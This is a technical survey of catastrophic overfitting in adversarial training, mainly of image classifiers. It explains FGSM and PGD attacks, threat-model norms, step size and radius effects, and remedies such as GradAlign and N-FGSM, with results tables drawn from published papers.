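# Catastrophic overfitting beyond single-step L-infinity image training

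## What catastrophic overfitting is and how it is recognised

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure that can occur during adversarial training, which aims to make a machine-learning model resist attacks by training it on inputs altered to raise its loss. The model keeps resisting the attack it is trained on, often better than before, but its resistance to stronger attacks falls to almost nothing, usually within one pass through the training data. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, observed this failure in image classifiers trained on attacks that take a single gradient step, and named it. Most later research has studied the same case. Researchers have since reported the same failure, or symptoms resembling it, in training with several attack steps, under other limits on what an attacker may change, in image segmentation and in language models. It is much less settled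 whether these are all the same phenomenon.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model answer wrongly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits got 89.4% of such examples wrong, while a network of the same kind trained on altered digits got 17.9% wrong. Both figures were measured with the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples, and error under that attack stays low when catastrophic overfitting occurs.

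Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that is now standard:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here x is an input with correct label y, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, which is high when the model answers badly, and δ is the change an attacker adds to x. The set S, known as the threat model, contains every change the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change in S that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those worst-case inputs.

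If training found the inner maximum for every input and reduced it to a small value, no allowed attack could succeed. Nobody can count on finding that maximum for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that computing the optimal adversarial example is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Training therefore relies on an attack that finds a reasonably high loss in limited time. Mądry and colleagues restarted a multi-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients do not lead to.

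An attack of N steps needs N gradient computations for every batch of training data, which according to Wong and colleagues typically makes adversarial training N times slower than ordinary training. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack. With the same speed-up techniques applied to both, reaching 45% robust accuracy on a standard image benchmark took 17.49 minutes with a seven-step attack and 6.34 minutes with a one-step attack. On larger models and datasets, the same ratio is the difference between days and weeks of training, which is why one-step attacks are appealing.

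### Four ways to limit the change

The threat model usually contains every change of size at most some radius ε, and size can be measured in several ways. One example of a change to a four-pixel image is δ = (3, −4, 0, 0).

| Limit | What it measures | Size of δ | What a limit of that size allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The largest change to any one coordinate | 4 | All four pixels may move by 4 |
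| L2 | Straight-line length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | One pixel by 5, or all four by 2.5 |
| L1 | The sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | One pixel by 7, or all four by 1.75 |
| L0 | The number of coordinates that change | 2 | Any two pixels, by any amount |

An L-infinity limit thus allows small changes everywhere, while an L0 limit allows large changes in a few places. The classic experiments use L-infinity with ε = 8/255. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so it can shift up or down by at most eight steps.

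### FGSM and PGD

The one-step attack in these experiments is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the loss near x as a straight-line function of the input:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$$

When each coordinate of δ may be anything between −ε and ε, the right-hand side is largest if every coordinate takes its full allowance in the direction of its own gradient. That gives the update

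$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Suppose two pixels have gradients 0.2 and −0.5, and ε is 0.1. FGSM raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, for a predicted rise in loss of 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. This is the worst allowed change for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is the worst only to the extent that the gradient stays constant throughout the allowed box. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

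Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and returns to the allowed set after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Π stands for that return. Under an L-infinity limit, it clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at every new point, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM takes one full step of size ε based on a single gradient. PGD-10 takes ten steps. For testing, researchers often use fifty steps and repeat the attack from ten random starting points.

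### The original case

Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training, which most researchers before 2020 regarded as useless against PGD, can produce robust networks in some settings. They trained a network with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point inside the allowed box, instead of from the image itself, raised PGD accuracy to 44.01%. A slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. In the runs that failed, the network was robust to PGD for a while and then suddenly lost all of that robustness.

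Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only raised the largest ε at which FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10, from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again zero.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest before-and-after figures, for ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) and the larger WideResNet-28-10.

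| Network, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, before collapse | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-18, after collapse | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, before collapse | 76.4% | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, after collapse | 79.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

After the collapse, the ResNet-18's accuracy on FGSM-attacked images is 99.3%, far higher than on clean images, so the attack now helps the model classify them. Clean accuracy hardly changes, and anyone watching only the clean and FGSM columns would conclude that training had suddenly started to go very well.

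The collapse came in the 23rd of 100 epochs (passes through the training data) at ε = 8/255, and in the 10th at 16/255. He and colleagues started the attack from the unmodified image and switched off weight decay, a standard regulariser, because these settings reliably reproduce the collapse. Their setup therefore illustrates the failure well but doesn't show how often it happens. The term "catastrophic overfitting" is not restricted to one-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) describes the failure only as more prevalent with them, and He and colleagues also produced it with several steps.

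### Three signs

Any claim of catastrophic overfitting in a new setting has to show three things:

- accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises;
- accuracy under a stronger attack falls to near zero;
- the fall is sudden.

Accuracy that survives PGD with only a few steps does not rule out a collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested closely spaced checkpoints of a collapsing network with three-step and ten-step PGD. Accuracy under the three-step attack rose to 86% just as accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead gradient-based attacks although successful attacks exist. Even fifty steps may not expose it fully. Two collapsed networks in the same paper kept about 25% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of strong attacks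 used as the standard test.

The sudden drop in robust accuracy also distinguishes a collapsed model from one that never became robust. Both end with a robust accuracy of zero, so only a curve over the course of training can tell them apart. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Pan saved a checkpoint every 25 batches and found that the collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

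Pan also turned the signs into a numerical test. A run counts as collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The 30-point threshold suits CIFAR-10 but would work badly on a harder task, where a model with only 30% robust accuracy could lose all of it without being counted as collapsed.

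It makes sense to require that the loss of robustness persist, because some collapses reverse without intervention. Others can be reversed by changing the training method for a short time. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes checking robust accuracy on a random validation batch every 20 training batches and switching briefly to ten-step PGD training whenever it drops beyond a threshold, which is enough for the model to regain its robustness.

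### Two things it is easily confused with

Robust overfitting is a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images late in a long training run. This is ordinary overfitting, in which the model fits its training images too closely. In catastrophic overfitting the model fits an attack too closely, so Wong and colleagues define it by a fall in PGD accuracy on the training images. Measuring PGD accuracy on those images is therefore a quick way to tell the two failures apart. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion also supports the distinction. Their regulariser kept FGSM training from collapsing for up to 200 epochs, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly reduced robustness on the test set.

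A model with a weak defence still resists strong attacks to some extent, so it has not collapsed. For example, Wong and colleagues used early stopping to rescue a plain FGSM run and kept a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.69% for one trained with seven PGD steps. A gap between accuracy under the training attack and accuracy under a stronger one is also weak evidence of collapse by itself, since Pan found gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy in healthy runs.

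### Two early explanations

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the allowed set, a property called local linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that FGSM training fails when this property is lost. They measure it by gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it, averaged over many images. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, as they do when the loss is linear, and a value near 0 means that they are almost perpendicular. During the collapse of their ResNet-18, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the directions chosen by FGSM and PGD diverged at the same time. They then reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting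 it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find particular filters responsible for the failure. Their account explains well why the one-step attack stops working, but it explains less about why training pushes a deep network into this state.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) identified what they call decision-boundary distortion along the FGSM direction. A collapsed network classifies an image correctly before any step and after the full step of ε, but misclassifies it at some point in between. FGSM tests only the full step, so it misses these errors, while PGD finds them. They measure distortion as the share of images, among those classified correctly with no step and with the full step, that some shorter step causes the model to misclassify. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10,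 distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD dropped sharply. It vanished between epochs 45 and 72, when robustness returned, and then both distortion and collapse returned permanently. The close match in timing doesn't show which of the two causes the other. Distortion is also a special case of lost local linearity, because a loss that rises and then falls along a line is not linear. Kim and colleagues proposed training on the shortest step that fools the model, but de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) later found in *Make Some Noise* that this did not prevent collapse in every setting. Newer explanations focus on self-fitting and weight drift instead.

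Two remedies from this period recur in almost all the later work. GradAlign, a regulariser from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises low gradient alignment. N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues, adds strong random noise to the image and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy point, without the usual clipping back to within ε of the original. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, and N-FGSM avoids nearly all of that slowdown.

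The success of N-FGSM complicates the local linearity explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. N-FGSM perturbations are longer on average, yet training does not collapse. With the default noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, a single coordinate can move by as much as 3ε. The results are still consistent with the broader claim that training avoids collapse when the loss stays locally linear, since de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface of their trained networks was as smooth as under GradAlign.

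### How often single-step training still collapses

The best recent evidence comes from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which reimplemented 21 training methods, 19 of them fast, and ran each three times with the same network, schedule and data. Its published tables do not count collapses and tend to hide them, because the benchmark averages each run's weights over time and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. A model that collapses at epoch 20 is therefore reported as it was before the collapse. For example, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 looks weak but stable in the table, with 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and a spread of only 0.30 points. When Pan retrained it under the same protocol, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

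Collapsed runs can only be counted from the training curves released with the benchmark, where Pan identified 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. There were 57 runs of the fast methods on CIFAR-10, so roughly one in five collapsed if the released curves are complete. The CIFAR-100 count may be too low because the best method there reaches only 32.64% accuracy under PGD-10, which leaves little room for a 30-point fall.

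Some collapses appear in results tables as large differences between seeds. ELLE, a method that explicitly encourages local linearity, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Three runs would give those figures if two scored about 47% and one about 3%. The PGD-50 results similarly suggest two runs near 52% and one near 37%, so the failed run probably seemed acceptable under that attack. GradAlign and N-FGSM were much more consistent, averaging 47.99% and 47.77% with spreads of around half a point. The strongest multi-step method reached 50.49% but took more than three times as long to train as N-FGSM.

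## Training with a few PGD steps

Adding steps to the training attack is the obvious way to avoid catastrophic overfitting. A second step increases computation by only about half, since two-step training takes three gradient computations per batch, including the weight update, and FGSM training takes two. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) tested how many steps are enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 with one, two, four and eight steps, and tracked their accuracy under seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained network's robustness collapsed after 19 epochs. The multi-step networks stayed robust throughout, and Wang and colleagues concluded that two steps prevent the failure.

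Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, reached a similar view from 200-epoch runs at the same radius. FGSM training collapsed around epoch 30 and FGSM with a random start around epoch 180, while seven-step training stabilized. They also measured the distance between a network's raw outputs on the FGSM and PGD versions of the same image. This distance grew rapidly at each collapse and stayed steady under seven-step training.

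Both papers tested only one radius and used short steps, so their results don't establish that training with a few PGD steps is immune to catastrophic overfitting. The steps were 4/255 for Wang and colleagues' two-step attack and 2/255 for all the longer attacks. By then there was already evidence that two-step training can fail at larger radii.

### Two steps at larger radii

Andriushchenko and Flammarion included PGD-2 training in their 2020 comparison. Their version takes two steps of ε/2 from the unmodified image. They trained each network for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 15 epochs on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over five seeds, of robust accuracy in percent under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

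| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 48.43 ± 0.40 | 9.92 ± 14.00 | 47.28 ± 0.26 | 14.30 ± 13.34 |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76 ± 0.77 | 29.80 ± 0.42 | 47.02 ± 0.83 | 31.26 ± 0.24 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 ± 0.79 | 33.24 ± 0.52 | 52.08 ± 0.49 | 38.32 ± 0.38 |

At 8/255, PGD-2 comes within two points of PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. At the larger radii, its average robustness falls sharply and the spread across runs becomes about as large as the average, which means that some runs kept much of their robustness while others lost it. Adding GradAlign, a regulariser that keeps gradients pointing the same way across the box of allowed perturbations, removes both the fall and the spread. It doesn't help at 8/255, where PGD-2 already works well. This is good evidence that PGD-2, like FGSM, fails through a loss of local linearity.

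The N-FGSM paper's experiments cover more radii and let us roughly count the failed runs. These are its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, again under 50-step PGD, with three seeds per entry.

| Radius | FGSM | FGSM, random start | Free training | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 56.33 | 54.87 | 53.18 | 57.39 | 58.85 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 46.08 | 46.03 | 49.58 | 51.33 |
| 10/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 39.87 | 43.30 | 45.02 |
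| 12/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.99 ± 16.26 | 38.13 | 39.93 |
| 14/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.89 ± 15.26 | 36.02 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.60 ± 13.37 | 32.22 |

The PGD-2 figures at 14/255 are consistent with three runs, two scoring about 34% and one about 1%. The figures at 16/255 fit one run at about 28% and two near zero. On this reading, none of the three PGD-2 runs collapsed at 12/255, one did at 14/255, and two did at 16/255. The CIFAR-100 results follow the same pattern at the same radii. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, all PGD-2 runs at 16/255 ended at 0.00% on both datasets.

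The radius at which PGD-2 starts to fail also depends on the training recipe. On SVHN at 8/255, all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs were robust, but in the N-FGSM experiments robust accuracy averaged 20.68%, with a spread of 18.56 points, and it was almost zero by 10/255. All of these figures come from finished models, so they show that robustness was lost but not how quickly.

### More steps and longer steps

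People who use more PGD steps usually make each one shorter, so PGD-10 differs from PGD-2 in both step count and step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, use steps of ε/5 for PGD-10 and ε/2 for PGD-2. To separate the effects of step count and step size, He et al. trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 with various combinations of the two.

In some of these settings, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero. Taking more steps did not prevent the collapse when each step was 12/255 or longer. When He and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and made each one longer, robust accuracy rose at first because the training examples became harder, then declined. They attribute the first part of the decline to robust overfitting and the last part to catastrophic overfitting.

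Their training settings made collapse more likely than usual. They trained for 100 epochs and describe the other settings as nearly the same as in their FGSM experiments, which used no weight decay. They also scored networks severely, by the lowest PGD-10 accuracy at any point in the second half of training, so a network that lost its robustness for one epoch and then recovered scored as badly as one that never recovered. This score is reasonable for testing whether collapse can happen, but it gives little information about how often a finished model would be useless.

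A step of 12/255 is also unusually long for a radius of 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 would take steps of 3.2/255 at that radius, and it remained robust. The experiment refutes the general claim that two or more steps are enough, but it gives no reason to distrust ordinary ten-step training under an L-infinity limit.

### Where the steps land

The update rule suggests why extra steps might stop helping once each step is long, but He and colleagues do not report testing this inference.

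When a PGD attack starts at the unmodified image with ε = 16 and a step size of 12, both in units of 1/255, the first step changes an input coordinate by 12 in the direction of its gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the second step increases the change to 24, the projection reduces it to 16, and later steps leave it there. If this happens at every coordinate, the attack ends at the same corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step.

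The same reasoning gives the end point of any two-step attack whose step size α lies between ε/2 and ε. Let s₁ be the sign of a coordinate's gradient at the original image and s₂ its sign after the first step. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the final change to that coordinate is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\, s_1 & \text{if } s_2 = s_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s_2 = -s_1 \end{cases}$$

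A two-step attack of this kind differs from FGSM only in the coordinates where the gradient changes sign between the two steps. If the loss is nearly linear, hardly any signs change, and the second step adds almost nothing. The second step becomes useful as the loss becomes less linear.

There is some evidence that a second attack step can react to growing curvature before robustness is lost. *SORA* introduces PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient that produces an FGSM example and the gradient at that example. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall, a sign of growing curvature, around batch 3775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged only around batch 3825. A second attack step uses much the same information as PertAlign.

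Step size determines at how many points the attack computes the gradient before it reaches the boundary. The table shows a coordinate whose gradient never changes sign, with ε = 16/255.

| Step size | Distances at which the attack computes a gradient before reaching the boundary | Steps needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 (FGSM) | 0 | 1 |
| 12/255 | 0, 12 | 2 |
| 8/255 (PGD-2) | 0, 8 | 2 |
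| 3.2/255 (PGD-10) | 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 | 5 |
| 2/255 | 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14 | 8 |

Suppose a network misclassifies an image only when the change lies between 3/255 and 9/255 along this path. An attack with steps of 12/255 skips the whole interval, and repeating the step at the boundary does not bring the perturbation back into the interval unless some gradients change sign. Collapsed networks do have such intervals. *SORA* reports that a collapsed network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy under FGSM with a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy with a step of 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and attributes it to training on perturbations that have a fixed, fairly large size and little variety.

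However, training on corners is not harmful by itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every ten-step PGD example to a corner of the box before training on it, at ε = 8/255. The resulting networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. They concluded that an iterative attack must find a corner with a high enough loss, and that variety among the training examples is not crucial. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of epsilon overfitting, in which lack of variety is itself the cause. The two results are compatible if variety serves mainly as a substitute for a thorough search that takes less computation. A ten-step attack searches the interior of the box before its result is moved to a corner, even if the network never trains on an interior point.

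They also ran PGD-2 at 8/255 from a random start, with steps as long as the radius. If the gradient signs are constant, two such steps reach a corner from any starting point in the box, yet these networks reached 48.07% without collapsing. Long steps relative to the radius are therefore not enough to cause a collapse at 8/255 in a short run. The geometry also doesn't explain a threshold at exactly 12/255, since steps of 8/255 reach the boundary just as quickly.

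### A PGD start before the FGSM step

If one-step training fails because its examples are too easy, a better starting point for the step should help. He and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea at ε = 16/255, running seven steps of PGD to find an adversarial starting point and then adding the usual single-step perturbation. Training was less stable than with a random start. The network sometimes regained its robustness after losing it, but it still collapsed after enough epochs.

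This attack computes more gradients than PGD-2, so the number of gradient computations is a poor guide to safety. The most natural explanation is the length of the last step. A step of 16/255 can move each coordinate far from the point that PGD found, and the network trains only on the final point. He and colleagues attribute the failure to self-fitting, in which the network learns to read the label from the perturbation itself. A stronger starting point does not prevent that. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a run with the same PGD start and a shorter final step.

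### Free training and reused perturbations

"Free" adversarial training approximates a multi-step attack with less computation. It repeats each batch several times, eight in these experiments, and uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to move the perturbation by a step of length ε. The perturbation carries over between repetitions, so by the last one it has accumulated several steps, but each step was computed on a slightly different network and was as long as the radius.

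In the N-FGSM experiments on CIFAR-10, free training failed at a larger perturbation radius than FGSM with a random start, but at a smaller one than PGD-2. At 12/255 its robust accuracy averaged 22.99%, which is consistent with two runs near 34% and one at zero. At 14/255 and above, all three runs ended at zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured 0.00% in every run at 16/255. In the N-FGSM experiments on SVHN, free training's robust accuracy fell from 59.31% at 6/255 to 0.01% at 8/255, while its accuracy on clean images stayed above 90%.

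Low or erratic results for free training can also come from runs that never learned the task, rather than from catastrophic overfitting. At 12/255 on SVHN, all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's free runs produced networks that give the same answer for every image. Such a network scores 18.50% on both clean and attacked images, which is the share of the most common digit. At the same radius in the N-FGSM experiments, however, free training gave 92.36% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD, which looks like catastrophic overfitting. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result was 43.16% with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Four successful runs at about 49% and one constant classifier would fit that large spread.

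ATTA, another shortcut, stores each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch, so a multi-step attack builds up during training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that lengthening the steps makes ATTA more robust up to a point, beyond which its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. At ε = 12/255 with steps of 15/255 or 18/255, training collapsed suddenly on images with large gradients but not on images with small ones. The paper's own method, ATAS, adapts the step size to each image and avoids the collapse even when its steps are longer than ATTA's.

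Reusing a stored perturbation has the same weakness as free training. The network has changed since the earlier steps were computed, so they may no longer point towards its current errors, and the attack depends heavily on the latest step. Neither method is therefore a fair test of several PGD steps computed on the current network. Their failures still matter in practice because both methods are meant to give much of the benefit of a multi-step attack with close to the compute of a single step.

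### Longer training

In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the term "delayed catastrophic overfitting" for collapse that appears only at a larger radius or in a longer training run than the one first tested. They compared 30-epoch and 200-epoch schedules on CIFAR-10. In the long schedule, N-FGSM collapsed on a ResNet-18 at radii of 18/255 and above, whereas in the short schedule it kept 10.96% accuracy under AutoAttack even at 26/255. ELLE, the linearity regulariser they propose, did not collapse in any of their long runs. An adaptive variant, ELLE-A, ended the long runs less robust than ELLE, which they attribute to ordinary robust overfitting.

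The same delay appears at the standard radius of 8/255. FGSM with a random start usually gets through a 30-epoch run without collapsing, and reached 45.10% robust accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, but Xie and colleagues saw it collapse around epoch 180. GradAlign's results also depend on the schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but in the N-FGSM experiments their default regularisation strength of 0.2 did not prevent collapse on a long schedule. Raising it to 0.632 gave the best final robustness.

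Long and short schedules differ in learning rate as well as number of epochs. The short schedule raises the learning rate and then lowers it steadily, while the 200-epoch schedule of Abad Rocamora and colleagues holds it at 0.1 for the first hundred epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that their short schedule acts as a hidden form of early stopping. They use this to explain why their PGD-2 runs did not collapse at 8/255, when the team that developed the LLR regulariser had seen PGD-2 training collapse. That team also used a different optimiser inside the attack, so the schedule may not fully explain the different results.

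There is much less evidence about how training length affects multi-step training. Xie and colleagues trained with seven steps for 200 epochs without collapse, but only at 8/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with PGD-10 at radii up to 26/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.42% at that largest radius, but they report PGD-10 only for the short schedule. He and colleagues trained at a large radius for 100 epochs and saw collapses, but they also changed the weight decay and used much larger steps. None of these experiments lengthens PGD-2 training while keeping everything else the same.

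### Radius, step size or step count?

A larger radius makes collapse more likely. Of the five methods tabulated above from the N-FGSM experiments, only PGD-10 kept its robustness at radii up to 16/255. But most recipes set the step size as a fraction of the radius, so a larger radius also means longer steps. For example, PGD-2 takes steps of 4/255 at a radius of 8/255 and steps of 8/255 at a radius of 16/255.

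Two single-step experiments suggest that much of the damage comes from the longer steps. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) varied the step size of FGSM with a random start while holding the radius at 8/255 or 16/255. At both radii, training collapsed when the step exceeded 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the radius at 8/255 and shortened the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping in both cases, robust accuracy rose from 36.35% to 45.35%, about what a random start achieves.

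The 8/255 limit on step size depends on the training schedule. At a radius of 8/255, FGSM training with a random start and a step of 10/255 does not catastrophically overfit in the usual 30-epoch run. Multi-step attacks may also tolerate longer steps than single-step ones, since the only figure for them is 12/255, from He and colleagues.

The evidence that step count is decisive is weaker. PGD-2 starts to fail at larger radii than FGSM, and PGD-10 does not fail at any radius in these comparisons, but the steps also get smaller as their number grows, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra steps alone. In the one experiment that varied step count and size separately, more steps did not prevent failure once each step was long. Researchers have also reported collapse with ten steps in L1 training and with twenty in L0 training. For L-infinity training, the evidence favours using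 extra steps to make each step shorter, and testing the result at the intended radius over the full intended schedule.

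## L2 training and norms between L2 and L-infinity

Most studies of catastrophic overfitting use an L-infinity limit, under which FGSM moves every input coordinate by the full ε, however small the gradient there. A one-step L2 attack moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient. One-step L2 training also collapses, although only at radii larger than researchers normally use, so the sign step is not necessary for collapse. The reason L-infinity training fails sooner is harder to identify, because changing the norm usually changes both the direction and the length of the step.

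### The best single step under an Lp limit

The Lp norm of a change δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ. It equals the L2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. A one-step attack treats the loss as linear, so it looks for the δ that maximises g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the image. Hölder's inequality limits how large this can be:

$$g \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|g\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

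The attack reaches this limit when each δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and |δᵢ|ᵖ is proportional to |gᵢ|^q. Since q/p = q − 1, the size of each change must be proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1). Scaling the whole vector to size ε gives

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{q-1}$$

At p = 2, q is also 2 and the step is the normalised gradient, εg/‖g‖₂. As p goes to infinity, q goes to 1 and the exponent goes to 0, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by ε, as in FGSM. The table shows the steps for two pixels with gradients 0.2 and −0.5 and ε = 0.1.

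| p | Change to the first pixel | Change to the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.037 | −0.093 |
| 4 | 0.069 | −0.094 |
| 32 | 0.096 | −0.099 |
| Infinity | 0.100 | −0.100 |

By p = 32 the step is almost the same as FGSM. No coordinate can exceed the vector's Lp norm, so all these steps stay inside the L-infinity box of radius ε. Lowering p while keeping ε fixed therefore weakens the training attack.

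### How far the sign step departs from the gradient

The product of g with its sign vector is the sum of its absolute values, ‖g‖₁. The sign vector has length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, provided that none of the gradients is exactly zero. The cosine of the angle between the two is therefore

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. If all coordinates of the gradient are equal in size, the cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is 1, and FGSM moves exactly along the gradient. If nearly all of the gradient is in one coordinate, the cosine is about 1/√3072, or 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. If the coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution centered at zero, the cosine is about 0.80.

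Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use this angle to explain the collapse. They borrow the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where it measures how many states an electron effectively occupies, and define a variant that is tied directly to the cosine:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \left(\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_4}\right)^4, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 = d\cos^2\theta$$

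Both count the coordinates that matter. If 300 coordinates have equal gradients and the rest are negligible, both ratios are about 300.

Their other measure, the entropy gap, starts from each coordinate's share of the gradient, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁:

$$\Delta H = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \log \rho_i \;+\; \sum_i \rho_i \log \rho_i$$

The first term is the unweighted average of −log ρᵢ over all coordinates. The second subtracts the Shannon entropy, which is the average of the same quantity with each coordinate weighted by its share ρᵢ. The difference is zero when all the shares are equal and about 0.69 when the gradient's entries are normally distributed.

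Mehouachi and Jabari hypothesize that collapse begins when the gradient concentrates in a few coordinates while the L-infinity step still changes every coordinate by the same amount. The training step is then poorly aligned with the gradient, and multi-step attacks exploit the difference.

### L2 training at small and large radii

Their starting point was a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed under PGD-50, while L2 training at a radius of 32/255 remained stable under L2 attacks of the same radius. But a sign step of 8/255 on 3,072 coordinates has an L2 length of 1.74, almost 14 times the L2 radius of 0.125 (32/255). An FGSM step with an L2 length of 0.125 would move each pixel value by less than 1/255, and FGSM training doesn't collapse with steps that short either. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about whether the norm matters.

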